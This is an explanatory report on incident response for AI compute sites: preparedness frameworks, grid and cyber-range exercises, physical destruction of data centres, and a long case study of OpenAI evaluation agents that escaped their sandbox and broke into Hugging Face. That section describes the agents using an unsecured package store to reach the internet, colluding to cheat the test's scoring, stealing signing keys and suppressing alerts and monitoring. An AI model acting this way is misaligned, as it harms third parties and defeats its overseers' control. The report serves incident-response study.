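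In February 2025, China's National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security incidents among the risks to monitor and prevent, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025, the standards committee TC260 issued a response guide that applies the four phases to generative AI services. The guide defines ten categories of incident and four levels of severity, and gives procedures for each phase. It covers model tampering and cyberattacks that use AI, and recommends automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

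One proposal would extend the framework to catastrophes. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) recommends that regulators require every leading developer to have a frontier safety policy. In such a policy, a company names dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and decides in advance what it will do if tests show that a model has reached a given level of capability. The policy belongs to the framework's prevention phase and the tests to its monitoring phase. China already requires companies to register public AI services, and under the proposal, registration would also require an adequate policy and a set of catastrophic-risk tests.

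The proposal would also have companies that run computing clusters watch for signs that an AI system was copying itself without permission and, in an emergency, cut off the hardware it needed. Both ideas draw on a 2025 RAND report, which worked out detection, escalation and containment procedures for a loss of control over AI.

The proposal is of limited use in most cluster emergencies because Zhang and colleagues are concerned with events that cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. That would include a fire that destroyed the whole Abilene campus, but not a corrupted run. They also compare their approach to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes, and acknowledge that response and recovery need further measures.

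Operators benefit from agreeing in advance on a threshold and the action it triggers, so that nobody has to negotiate during the crisis. However, a company can later abandon such an agreement. Zhang and colleagues note that in February 2026 Anthropic, citing collective action problems, dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. They see this as a reason to put the requirements into binding rules.

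### Tabletop exercises on AI incidents

For the recovery phase, Zhang and colleagues recommend regular tabletop exercises based on past incidents and near misses. The US government held its first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents in June 2024. According to CISA, more than 50 AI experts from government and industry spent four hours at a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia, responding to a fictional cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system. A second exercise, with a financial services scenario, took place in San Francisco that September.

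The exercises focused more on cooperation than on repair. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists their aims as finding opportunities to share information, working out how government and companies should deal with each other, and identifying areas where they could work together. CISA used the lessons in a playbook it published in January 2025. The playbook contains checklists of what a company should report about an AI incident and explains how CISA handles the information, which companies share voluntarily.

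A playbook like this can save time when model weights are stolen and a company needs to know whom to call and what the agency will ask. It would help much less with a corrupted training run or a cooling failure, when the developer, the cloud company and the building's operator need to cooperate with one another. The specialists who took part in the exercises had also come prepared to discuss an AI incident, so the exercises couldn't show whether a night shift would recognise one.

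### Power-grid exercises and data centres

The most relevant large exercise on physical emergencies is GridEx, in which participants practise responding to attacks on the North American power grid every two years. NERC, the body that oversees the grid's reliability, runs it through its information-sharing centre. According to SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, staff take part from their own workplaces for two days. They receive invented reports in a planned sequence, practise their internal procedures and exchange simulated messages with other organisations. A control team near Washington watches and collects lessons.

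More than 370 organisations took part in the GridEx VIII exercise in November 2025, 48% more than in 2023, according to APPA (2025), the association of publicly owned US utilities. RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026) reports that the scenario included a sporting event, drones and military threats. On the third day, executives and officials discussed the policy decisions the emergency would require. NERC also offered simpler versions of the exercise, and participation by small and medium-sized utilities rose 70%.

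Communications have been a recurring problem. In the 2021 exercise, an imagined attack by a hostile state left communications "severely strained", which HSToday reports could have practically halted the restoration of power. The 2023 scenario knocked out the main facility for the hotline NERC uses to reach grid coordinators. NERC decided to add a backup, according to Daily Energy Insider. The exercise report also recommended extra voice and data links between control centres, which was one of its most expensive suggestions. One aim of the 2025 exercise was to find remaining weak points in the chain of main and backup channels. Repeated exercises can lead to specific repairs, though a weakness may take years to fix.

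If the operator of an AI cluster keeps its contact list, chat system and emergency plan on the company's own network, an intruder who takes over that network can read or disable them. The operator can prepare for this by keeping a printed copy of the plan and a second way to reach people that doesn't depend on the usual logins.

NERC named natural gas, water and telecommunications as the other industries that participated in 2025. It did not list data centres, although they can now affect the whole grid. In 2024, a fault on a transmission line caused data centres drawing about 1,500 megawatts to disconnect at once, according to APPA. That is nearly twice the capacity of the computing equipment at Abilene. NERC compared the effect to a large nuclear plant suddenly starting up, because the power those sites had been using became surplus on the grid. NERC added that existing grid models don't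 represent such loads accurately.

A joint exercise could settle how quickly large data centres may reconnect after such a disconnection, and who gives the order. If every site reconnects as soon as its own equipment is ready, this could disrupt the grid again. NERC published its report on lessons from the 2025 GridEx exercise in March 2026, and APPA (2026) says the report also covers improvements planned for the next one, in 2027. It would be sensible to include the operators of large AI campuses in that exercise.

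### A simulated network with nobody defending it

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has built simulated company networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a much harder range with no planted way in.

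Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes separate domains for corporate work, management and research, with protected internal traffic and special workstations for administrators. The models started with a network connection but no password for any of the domains, and had to gain administrative control of the research domain's Windows systems.

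| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Never succeeded | None | None |

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs. The five hours in the title must refer to an unusually fast run, since the median run took about three times as long.

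These runs are strong evidence that an operator can no longer assume a well-configured network will keep out an attacker with little money or skill, if that attacker can get a model like these without its safeguards. AISI had turned the safeguards off. It had also left a router misconfigured, which let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, so the runs tested the outer defences less than AISI intended. Some Windows protections were off, and the newest patches were missing. But more money or help from a skilled person could have made the models more effective.

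The runs provide almost no evidence about emergency response. The Zero Energy network had defensive tools that protected its machines automatically, but it had no security team, so nobody could investigate an alert or revoke a password. Such tests have long had this problem. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, criticised traditional hacking challenges for representing defensive monitoring poorly, and described AISI's plans to add defensive tools to its ranges.

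A team on duty might have had many hours to notice GPT-6.2 Astra. One that took an hour to detect and contain the intruder could have stopped a typical run, but many runs would have finished if alerts went unread until the next working day. AISI could measure response times by repeating the test with defenders present and recording when they first noticed the attack and when they stopped it. The results would probably vary a good deal between teams. Geller (2026), in *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results*, reports that two of CISA's simulated attacks on real organisations turned out very differently.

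### What only a live test can show

A tabletop exercise is good at revealing confusion about roles and decisions. The leader might announce at the start that the head of security is on a flight, then ask who can approve a stoppage that would cost $400,000. If two people answer, or nobody does, the company has found a problem in an afternoon. The same exercise can show that the cloud company and the developer interpret their contract differently.

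Participants in a tabletop exercise have to assume that the technical parts of the plan work as written. If the plan allows an hour for restarting the job, they plan around an hour. Lablup's cluster once needed more than eight hours to start a job that should have started in minutes. With an eight-hour restart, the $44,000 stop described earlier would cost about $273,000. An operator that relied on the shorter restart time would stop its runs too readily and promise customers a recovery time it couldn't meet.

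Some live tests are small. Someone can call the emergency number at three in the morning and time how long it takes to get an answer, or revoke a test account's credentials and check that it loses access everywhere. Engineers can load a checkpoint on a few spare nodes and compare the next training steps with the original run. This shows whether the file is complete and usable, but not whether storage can supply thousands of nodes at once. Lablup's storage problem, for example, didn't appear in small trials.

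A failover test switches work from one system to another while both are running. For a service that answers users' requests, the operator can shut off one availability zone and see whether the others handle the traffic. A building's staff can switch to the backup pumps under full load. Few companies have a second large cluster sitting idle, so the nearest equivalent for training is a full restore test, in which the operator saves a checkpoint, stops the job, restarts it on all the nodes and times the process.

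A full restore test that takes an hour on 16,384 accelerators costs about $33,000 at $2 per accelerator-hour. Four a year would use less than 0.05% of the cluster's time, and the operator can lower the cost by running them when maintenance would interrupt the job anyway. The risk that the job won't restart is more serious than the cost, so the team should keep several older checkpoints and run the test when the people who can fix a failed restart are at work.

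## How two companies responded to the 2026 intrusion by AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents came from an evaluation at OpenAI, and nobody had told them to attack anything outside the test. Security teams at both companies had to respond, and the companies later published enough detail to follow parts of the response hour by hour.

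The evaluation, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access. The sandboxes could still fetch software from Artifactory, an OpenAI-hosted package store with its own internet connection. The agents used flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet, then used leaked credentials and further flaws to take over some of Hugging Face's servers.

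Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the agents' records at OpenAI for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages through Artifactory and about 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. OpenAI reports that the agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

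### The two timelines

| Stage | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| First misuse | 20 April, an unexpected file in Artifactory; 8 May, the first attempted attack on it | 13 May, use of a leaked customer token; 11 July, entry to its own servers |
| First discovery | About 26 May | By 13 July |
| First cleanup | 5–6 July | 13 July |
| Recurrence | 8 July | None reported |
| Detection after the recurrence | 19 July | Not applicable |
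| Containment | 19–20 July for the evaluation, 29 July for the last copy it found of the models involved | 13 July |
| Notice to the other company | 20 July | 20 July, in reply |
| Public disclosure | 21 July | 16 July |

Published accounts differ on some dates. Nanos and colleagues date the attack on Hugging Face from 9 July, but on that day the agents were still taking over an outside machine to use as a base. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* dates their entry into Hugging Face's own systems to 11 July, which matches OpenAI's log. Nanos and colleagues also give 15 July for Hugging Face's announcement, but Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) is dated 16 July.

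Other differences come from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, three weeks before its full report. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, used the talk to date the first misuse to 8 May and OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face to 16 July. OpenAI's report adds the file from April and moves the contact to 17 July. According to noze's *OpenAI and Hugging Face at Black Hat 2026* (2026), press reports of the talk dated the agents' takeover of Artifactory to either 26 June or 4 to 6 July. OpenAI's log supports 26 June, and the later dates are when the outage and cleanup happened.

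These intervals use the companies' own records, in UTC:

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| First attempted attack on Artifactory to the outage that exposed the problem (8 May–4 July) | 57 days |
| First sighting by OpenAI staff to the first cleanup (about 26 May–5 July) | About 40 days |
| Rebuilt Artifactory online to renewed internet access (6–8 July) | 47 hours |
| Renewed internet access to the first theft from Hugging Face's servers (8–11 July) | Just over 3 days |
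| Renewed internet access to OpenAI's alert (8–19 July) | 11.5 days |
| OpenAI's alert to its first move to stop the evaluation (19 July) | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Whole campaign in Hugging Face's records (9–13 July) | About 4.5 days |
| Activity inside Hugging Face's systems (11–13 July) | About 2.5 days |
| Hugging Face's disclosure to OpenAI's discovery of its own role (16–20 July) | 4 days |

Hugging Face's 2.5 days began on a Saturday. Daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) show that 7,677 of the campaign's 17,613 recorded actions, or 44%, took place that day. The agents went from running code on one server to administrator-level control in several clusters in less than 13 hours, so a team that first checked its alerts on Monday morning would have been far too late to prevent this. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that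 a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that weekend cover was a weakness.

OpenAI's security alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also came at weekends, the last at about 5 a.m. San Francisco time on a Sunday. OpenAI doesn't blame the timing for any delay.

### Warnings that did not stop the tests

OpenAI had at least two warnings before the outage. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

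The 27 June decision matters most because detection had worked and the diagnosis was largely right. OpenAI doesn't explain the decision, but staff may have taken the alerts for normal test activity, since an evaluation of hacking skills is bound to set off hacking alerts. Stopping the run and investigating properly would have given OpenAI two weeks to fix the problem before the agents entered Hugging Face.

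The June responders had already identified the message board, but when Artifactory crashed a week later, the leaders in charge of the response didn't know about it or understand its significance, according to OpenAI. A shared record of past alerts for each system might have informed them.

### Why the first cleanup failed

On 5 July, responders found an unauthorised Artifactory user account and add-ons that let agents run commands. They took Artifactory offline, kept its storage as evidence, revoked the agents' credentials and built a fresh copy. They also blocked the flaw that had let agents become administrators. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new copy failed, so the repair may have looked successful.

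OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that staff did not yet understand what the message board and internet access meant for containment. The rebuild erased the old messages only as a side effect. It left several causes of the problem in place:

- Artifactory still had its internet connection, and agents found other flaws that let them use it.
- It still accepted some requests without a login, so agents could leave messages in the names of folders.
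- OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the activity while the earlier message board existed. During one of the training runs behind that model, agents increasingly shared data with each other without permission.
- ExploitGym still contained tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 22% accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the new board.

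Closing the hole, changing the passwords and rebuilding the machine is a sensible response to an outside intruder, who then has to find another way in. But in this case the intruders were AI agents run by OpenAI, which approved a restart on 7 July. Its researchers launched tens of thousands of agents over the following days. A safer restart would have used a few agents without access to Artifactory, with someone watching what they did.

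### Why each company had half the picture

Hugging Face could see the attack but couldn't tell who was behind it. The agents worked partly through other companies' machines and public web tools, which hid where the commands came from. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion, it had already told the police but didn't know which AI model was responsible.

Hugging Face had clues that pointed to OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues found that Hugging Face had rejected some agents as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server. Hugging Face's investigation also turned up the address of OpenAI's Artifactory. An address can belong to an attacker, another victim or a machine used as a relay, so these clues didn't prove who was responsible, but they were a reason to contact OpenAI.

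OpenAI held records of the agents' reasoning and messages, but its automated monitors, which check models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, did not cover these evaluations. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected its own data. The alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's network, where agents were still breaking into systems.

On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after its own breach. Its evidence also included the same outside account and OpenAI's address, and the two companies realised they were investigating the same attack.

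OpenAI and Hugging Face might have made the connection on 17 July if they had compared lists of suspicious addresses and accounts. Hugging Face's first public post included no such list. Making the connection earlier could have let OpenAI stop the agents before they gained administrator control of one of its research clusters on 19 July.

### Reading the logs with an open-weight model

Hugging Face's monitoring used a language model to sort security alerts, which helped to reveal the intrusion. To analyse the more than 17,000 recorded actions, its staff first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. Nanos and colleagues name Anthropic's Opus and Fable as models that refused.

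The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Running it on their own machines also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. The model helped them reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials the agents had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face's advice to test a model and have it ready before an attack is sound, even though the company has a commercial interest in promoting open models, as Nanos and colleagues hint. Wijk and colleagues had similar trouble with the safety filters on an OpenAI model and could work properly only after OpenAI turned them off. Most companies under attack can't count on getting that kind of help during a weekend.

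Fast analysis by AI still needs checking. Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to read about 1,300 very long records and found that the agents made serious mistakes. One agent missed a large amount of data for a chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. In an emergency, such errors could leave a stolen credential in use. Investigators can reduce this risk by checking the model's list of credentials against login records.

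### What revoking credentials achieved

At Hugging Face, revoking credentials helped shut the agents out. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents discovered on 13 July that their keys no longer worked, and one agent told the others. Another mistook the loss of access for an overloaded service and decided to wait.

It is harder to tell how much harm the lockout prevented, because activity had already fallen sharply. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, had stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July for reasons that Wijk and colleagues couldn't determine. But the remaining agents were still dangerous, and they downloaded Hugging Face's source code at about 00:50 on 13 July.

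At OpenAI, revoking credentials on 5 July didn't stop agents from using routes that needed no login. On 13 July, agents stole the key that Artifactory used to sign administrator credentials. Anyone with that key could make new credentials, so cancelling the existing ones would have done little to keep them out. On 19 July, agents using a different OpenAI model found the stolen key material in a readable part of Artifactory's storage and made themselves administrators again. Besides cancelling passwords and accounts, responders therefore have to replace stolen signing keys and search for copies of them.

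### What the companies changed

Hugging Face closed the flaws that the agents had used to get in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. It also tightened the rules on which programs can run on its clusters. According to Nanos and colleagues, the affected cluster had no rule during the attack to reject containers configured to have special control over the host.

OpenAI's changes are broader:

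- High-risk code must run in separate virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls.
- Monitors now read the reasoning of advanced models in all training and evaluations that use tools.
- Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.
- New rules will define who has to respond, who can stop a run and who can approve its restart.
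- OpenAI is developing tools to stop a whole type of evaluation at once, including automatically if nobody answers an alert.

The events of 19 July show why the 30-minute rule could help. The alert came at 12:03, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, took full control of a host machine and created a new administrator account. If the alert had reached staff at once, the rule would have required a pause by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets.

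The rule might not have helped on 27 June, because the alert was real and staff chose to let the run continue. For cases like that, OpenAI plans to define which behaviours require escalation, including attempts to bypass boundaries and unauthorised communication between agents.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It based that estimate on replaying old records through monitors it had improved using what it learned from the incident, so the estimate may overstate how early the monitors would catch a new kind of attack. Agents may also interfere with monitoring. The 956 secrets included credentials for OpenAI's security sensors, and *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company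 had been able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) warn that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents.

Outside checks on OpenAI's response are limited. Wijk and colleagues studied the agents' behaviour up to 13 July, but their agreement with OpenAI excluded assessing how well its safeguards, investigation and repairs worked. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate the main findings, but the public account of the response still comes from OpenAI.

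### California's lawsuit and how common such failures are

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Boone reports that the lawsuit accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and creating a public nuisance by developing advanced models without necessary safeguards. Bonta wants the court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices at issue. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The state still has to prove its allegations.

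OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It pointed to its published reports, the independent investigation and its stronger safeguards. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had said in July that he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

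The July incident shows that a test can turn into an attack on another company, and that OpenAI took longer to act on warnings than to receive the first one. One incident can't show how often such failures happen, but the lawsuit includes one possible figure. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the suit alleges OpenAI officials told the state they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The suit also accuses the company of refusing to provide details of all the incidents it knew about.

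That number doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI (2026), which said in July that it had found no other activity as serious or extensive as the attack on Hugging Face. Some of the 80 incidents could be minor, such as an agent briefly opening a forbidden web page. To calculate a failure rate, investigators would need a clear definition of lost control and the total number of test runs. They would also need to know how long each incident went unnoticed.

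## How operators responded to destroyed and burning data centres

OpenAI and Hugging Face could rebuild their systems on hardware that still worked. An operator whose building has burned must first find other machines, and may have lost its data too. Amazon and the Russian internet company Yandex faced this problem in 2026 after drone strikes, as did the South Korean government in 2025 after an accidental fire. Most of the damaged sites ran ordinary websites, banking apps and government services, but two of Yandex's sites also held supercomputers for training AI models.

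### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, groups its data centres into regions, each with several availability zones. Each zone is one or more data centres designed to fail independently of the other zones in the region. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the zones back each other up if one has a fire or a power cut. The AWS regions in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain had three zones each.

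On 1 March 2026, what AWS called "objects" hit a data centre in one of the Emirati zones and started a fire. 404 Media reported that firefighters switched off the building's power and generators, and that AWS needed permission to turn the power back on. A second zone lost power and the third had connection problems, according to The Stack. AWS later confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its Emirati data centres and that a nearby strike had damaged a site in Bahrain. Water from firefighting added to the damage in some places, according to a company notice quoted in Fortune (2026).

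AWS told customers on 2 March to move important data out of the Emirati region. This was difficult at first because, as EnterpriseAM's *AWS signals its Mideast services aren’t coming back online soon* reports, the main storage service was getting better at accepting new data but still couldn't reliably return what customers had already stored.

AWS first estimated that repairs would take at least a day, then stopped giving a date, and on 30 April said that restoring service would take several months. It urged customers to move whatever they could still reach and to restore the rest from remote backups, according to Tom's Hardware. It also stopped charging customers in both regions. Waiving the charges for March alone cost an estimated $150 million, according to an Ars Technica report copied on macaw.me.

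Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that a second zone in Bahrain failed in April and took the whole region offline. On 15 September, 198 days after the first strike, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the three Emirati zones. It was still working on the other two. Most customers had resumed work in other regions by then, but AWS has not published how many lost data permanently or how much they lost, according to CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss*.

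### Why three zones were not enough

AWS said the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". According to the security company DataFlowX, AWS's main storage service can survive the loss of one availability zone but not two. This design is reasonable if zones fail independently, because two will then almost never fail at the same time.

Suppose each of three zones has a one in 1,000 chance of being destroyed in a given year. If *p* is that chance and the zones fail independently, the chance of losing at least two is

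3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ ≈ 0.000003, or about one in 330,000

Suppose instead that the only danger is a war. The chance that one reaches the region in a given year is one in 500, and if it does, each zone has a 50% chance of being destroyed. The annual risk to any single zone is still one in 1,000, which is half of one in 500. But if a war reaches the region, the chance of losing at least two zones is also 50%.

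| Chance in a year | Independent failures | War as a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Losing one particular zone | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Losing at least two of the three | About 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Losing all three | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 4,000 |

Assuming independence therefore understates the risk of losing two zones by a factor of more than 300, and of losing all three by 250,000. This error would not show up in failure records for single zones, because the risk of losing one zone is the same in both columns (first row).

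Keeping a copy outside the war's reach reduces the risk of losing the data far more than adding another zone inside it. If a distant site has an independent one in 1,000 risk of loss, the chance of losing that copy along with all three zones is one in 4 million. A copy in a neighbouring country may be at risk from the same war.

### Moving out during the emergency

Kong, an AWS customer whose software manages traffic between applications, ran its Middle East service in the UAE. Its incident log, *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026), shows engineers moving the service to Bahrain on 2 March. They expected to finish within a few hours, but important AWS services in Bahrain stopped responding. They had moved everything by the next morning, about 40 hours after the first errors, although some functions were still limited.

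On 5 March, Kong found that one set of internet addresses still pointed to the failed region. A rehearsal might have caught this oversight. On 2 April, a month after the move, Kong announced an indefinite outage because its new region had also failed. It advised customers to switch to Europe, Australia, India or the United States.

In bubbles.town's *When “Multi-Region Strategy” Means “Outrunning a Military Conflict”*, a software consultant describes spending about a week moving a customer's platform from Bahrain to Europe by hand, because the strikes had also broken the automatic migration tools. The platform served millions of people in seven countries. A recovery plan can fail if it relies on software running in the damaged region.

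Customers who already had a working copy elsewhere had an easier task. The data company Snowflake advised customers who used replication, which keeps an up-to-date copy in another region, to switch to that copy (Snowflake's *AWS* (2026)). The ride-hailing company Careem was fully operational again by 3 March, according to Tech Newsday's *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE*. These accounts don't compare companies that had rehearsed a move with companies that hadn't, so the argument for rehearsal is based on the kinds of mistakes people made.

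### Yandex's data centres and supercomputers

Ukrainian drones hit three of Yandex's six data centres over four nights in October 2026. The first strike, on the night of 7–8 October, started a fire at Sasovo and halted operations there. The second disabled several modules at Kaluga, and the third halted operations at Vladimir. Ukraine called the strikes a response to Russian attacks on its own data centres. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) lists failures in Yandex's email, payment, storage and taxi services, and problems with other companies' websites and with glucose monitoring services for people with diabetes. Some Yandex Pay users could not access their money to buy food.

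By 10 November, Yandex had restored access to 97.16% of its cloud customers' data. It said the remaining 2.84% could not be recovered because the equipment was too badly damaged and those customers had no backups on its platform. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) estimates the loss at roughly 100,000 terabytes. Yandex said customers who used its backup tools lost nothing.

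Yandex put the responsibility on customers in its explanation, but it had left backups off unless a customer turned them on. ServerNews' *Доступ более чем к 97 % данных Yandex Cloud восстановлен* (2026) reports that Yandex now turns them on by default for each new virtual machine, and that customers can opt out. Other cloud companies could make this inexpensive change before they have a fire, and it would protect customers who never think about backups.

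Sasovo held two of Yandex's three supercomputers, and Vladimir held the third. Specialists interviewed by the Russian science outlet T-invariant thought all three had probably suffered serious damage, even if the flames never reached them. The sites cool their machines with outside air, so fans could have drawn in soot. Soot conducts electricity and can cause short circuits when it settles between the fine wires on a circuit board. The specialists expected cleaning to take months and replacing ruined NVIDIA chips to take years (Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026)).

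On 26 October, Yandex announced that all three of its supercomputers were undamaged and that it had moved them to new sites, though they were not yet back in service. Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said the machines work independently, so Yandex can put them in different places. Yandex knows the state of its machines better than outside experts do, but it also had reason to reassure investors. The Moscow Times' *Yandex Suspends 2026 Guidance After Data Centers Come Under Fire* (2026) reports that it withdrew its financial forecast for the year three days after the announcement.

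If the specialists had been right, backups would not have helped much, because operators can copy data cheaply in advance, but a second set of accelerators costs as much as the first. Experts cited by the newspaper Kommersant expected Yandex to need about six months to replace its damaged equipment. Accelerators could take longer, because Yandex's supercomputers use NVIDIA A100s, which Russia can't easily replace, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

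### The battery fire in Daejeon

A maintenance mistake can do as much damage to a data centre. On 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, which runs computers for South Korean government agencies. Workers were about to move the backup batteries to the basement to get them away from the servers. In November, police concluded that the workers had switched off the main power but not the separate breakers on the battery racks, and had not insulated the connections.

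Firefighters needed about 22 hours to put the fire out. The interior ministry reported that the fire had destroyed 96 systems. Staff also had to shut down hundreds of systems that had not burned, because the cooling had failed. The ministry first counted 647 systems out of service, but this count was too low because the software that held the full inventory was also offline. Two weeks later the ministry raised the number to 709. Operators could avoid such a miscount by keeping a current list of systems, owners and restart priorities outside the data centre.

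Most of the systems had backups both in the building and at a remote site. The main exception was G-Drive, a shared drive where civil servants kept their documents. The government lost all 858 terabytes of it, and said the drive was too large for its outside backup system. The size made a backup more expensive but still possible, since a connection carrying 10 billion bits per second can copy 858 terabytes in about eight days, and after that only the changes need copying.

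After about two weeks, the ministry had restored 193 of the 709 systems, or 27%. It restored the last ones at the end of December, about three months after the fire.

### What made recovery possible

| | AWS in the Gulf | Yandex | Daejeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Drone strikes | Drone strikes | Battery fire during maintenance |
| Lost for good | Data held only in Bahrain or only in one Emirati zone | 2.84% of cloud customers' data | An 858-terabyte shared drive |
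| What saved other data | Copies outside the region, and data that stayed readable | Backups and salvaged equipment | Remote backups and hardware that had not burned |
| Recovery time | Repairs unfinished after more than six months | About a month for most data, perhaps six for equipment | About three months |

In all three cases, whether the cause was a missile, a drone or careless electrical work, operators permanently lost only data that had no usable copy outside the damaged equipment. The cases also show that a backup alone doesn't restore a service. South Korea had copies of most of its systems but still needed three months to restore them, because it had to repair the building and find machines to run them on.

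AWS customers could usually find those machines, because AWS had ordinary servers to spare in other regions. A bank's app needs a small share of a region's capacity, which the bank can rent in Frankfurt or Mumbai within hours. Banks and governments may need permission to store data abroad, which they have to settle before an emergency. AI computing capacity is much scarcer. The head of an AWS partner company says in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) that people don't realise how scarce computing capacity is, including capacity for running AI models.

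### What carries over to a single large training site

Off-site backup is easier to arrange for a training site than for a cloud region, because a developer can decide by itself to copy everything needed to resume a run, whereas a cloud company holds the data of thousands of customers with different backup habits. If a full checkpoint takes up 10 terabytes, a 100-gigabit-per-second connection can send it to another site in about 13 minutes, so an hourly copy is feasible.

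Operators have to make the remote copy before an emergency, because there may be no power for a last save. In the UAE, firefighters shut off the generators as well as the mains. The remote site also needs the training data, the code and the keys that decrypt the checkpoints. The developer should store the keys separately from the checkpoints to guard against theft.

The developer then still has no cluster. Take a run on 16,384 accelerators and a site that needs six months, or 182 days, to recover. At $2 per accelerator-hour, the lost computing time is worth

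16,384 × 182 × 24 × $2 ≈ $143 million

A training site that copies its work to a remote location every hour would normally lose at most an hour of training, worth about $33,000. For such a site, losing capacity is therefore thousands of times more expensive than losing recent work, and backups don't restore capacity.

Few companies would keep 16,384 accelerators idle for such an emergency. A developer with several sites could instead decide in advance which research jobs to stop so that its most important run can continue. A smaller replacement cluster would also help, though the rest of the run would take at least twice as long on half as many accelerators. A developer that depends on one rented campus could negotiate priority access to another in its contract. It won't know whether the software works on different hardware until it has loaded a checkpoint there and trained for a few steps.

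Moving the surviving machines, as Yandex did, is less likely to work for the largest sites. Yandex's supercomputers date from 2021 and work independently of one another. Few other places could supply enough power and cooling for a campus like Abilene at short notice.

### Protecting the buildings

The Council on Foreign Relations argues that data centres are especially vulnerable because they are large, can't move and rely on tightly connected systems. It adds that no cloud company in the Gulf can reasonably promise customers that the disruptions won't recur. Iran has threatened the Stargate UAE campus, which was originally planned to cover ten square miles. The project is reportedly under review.

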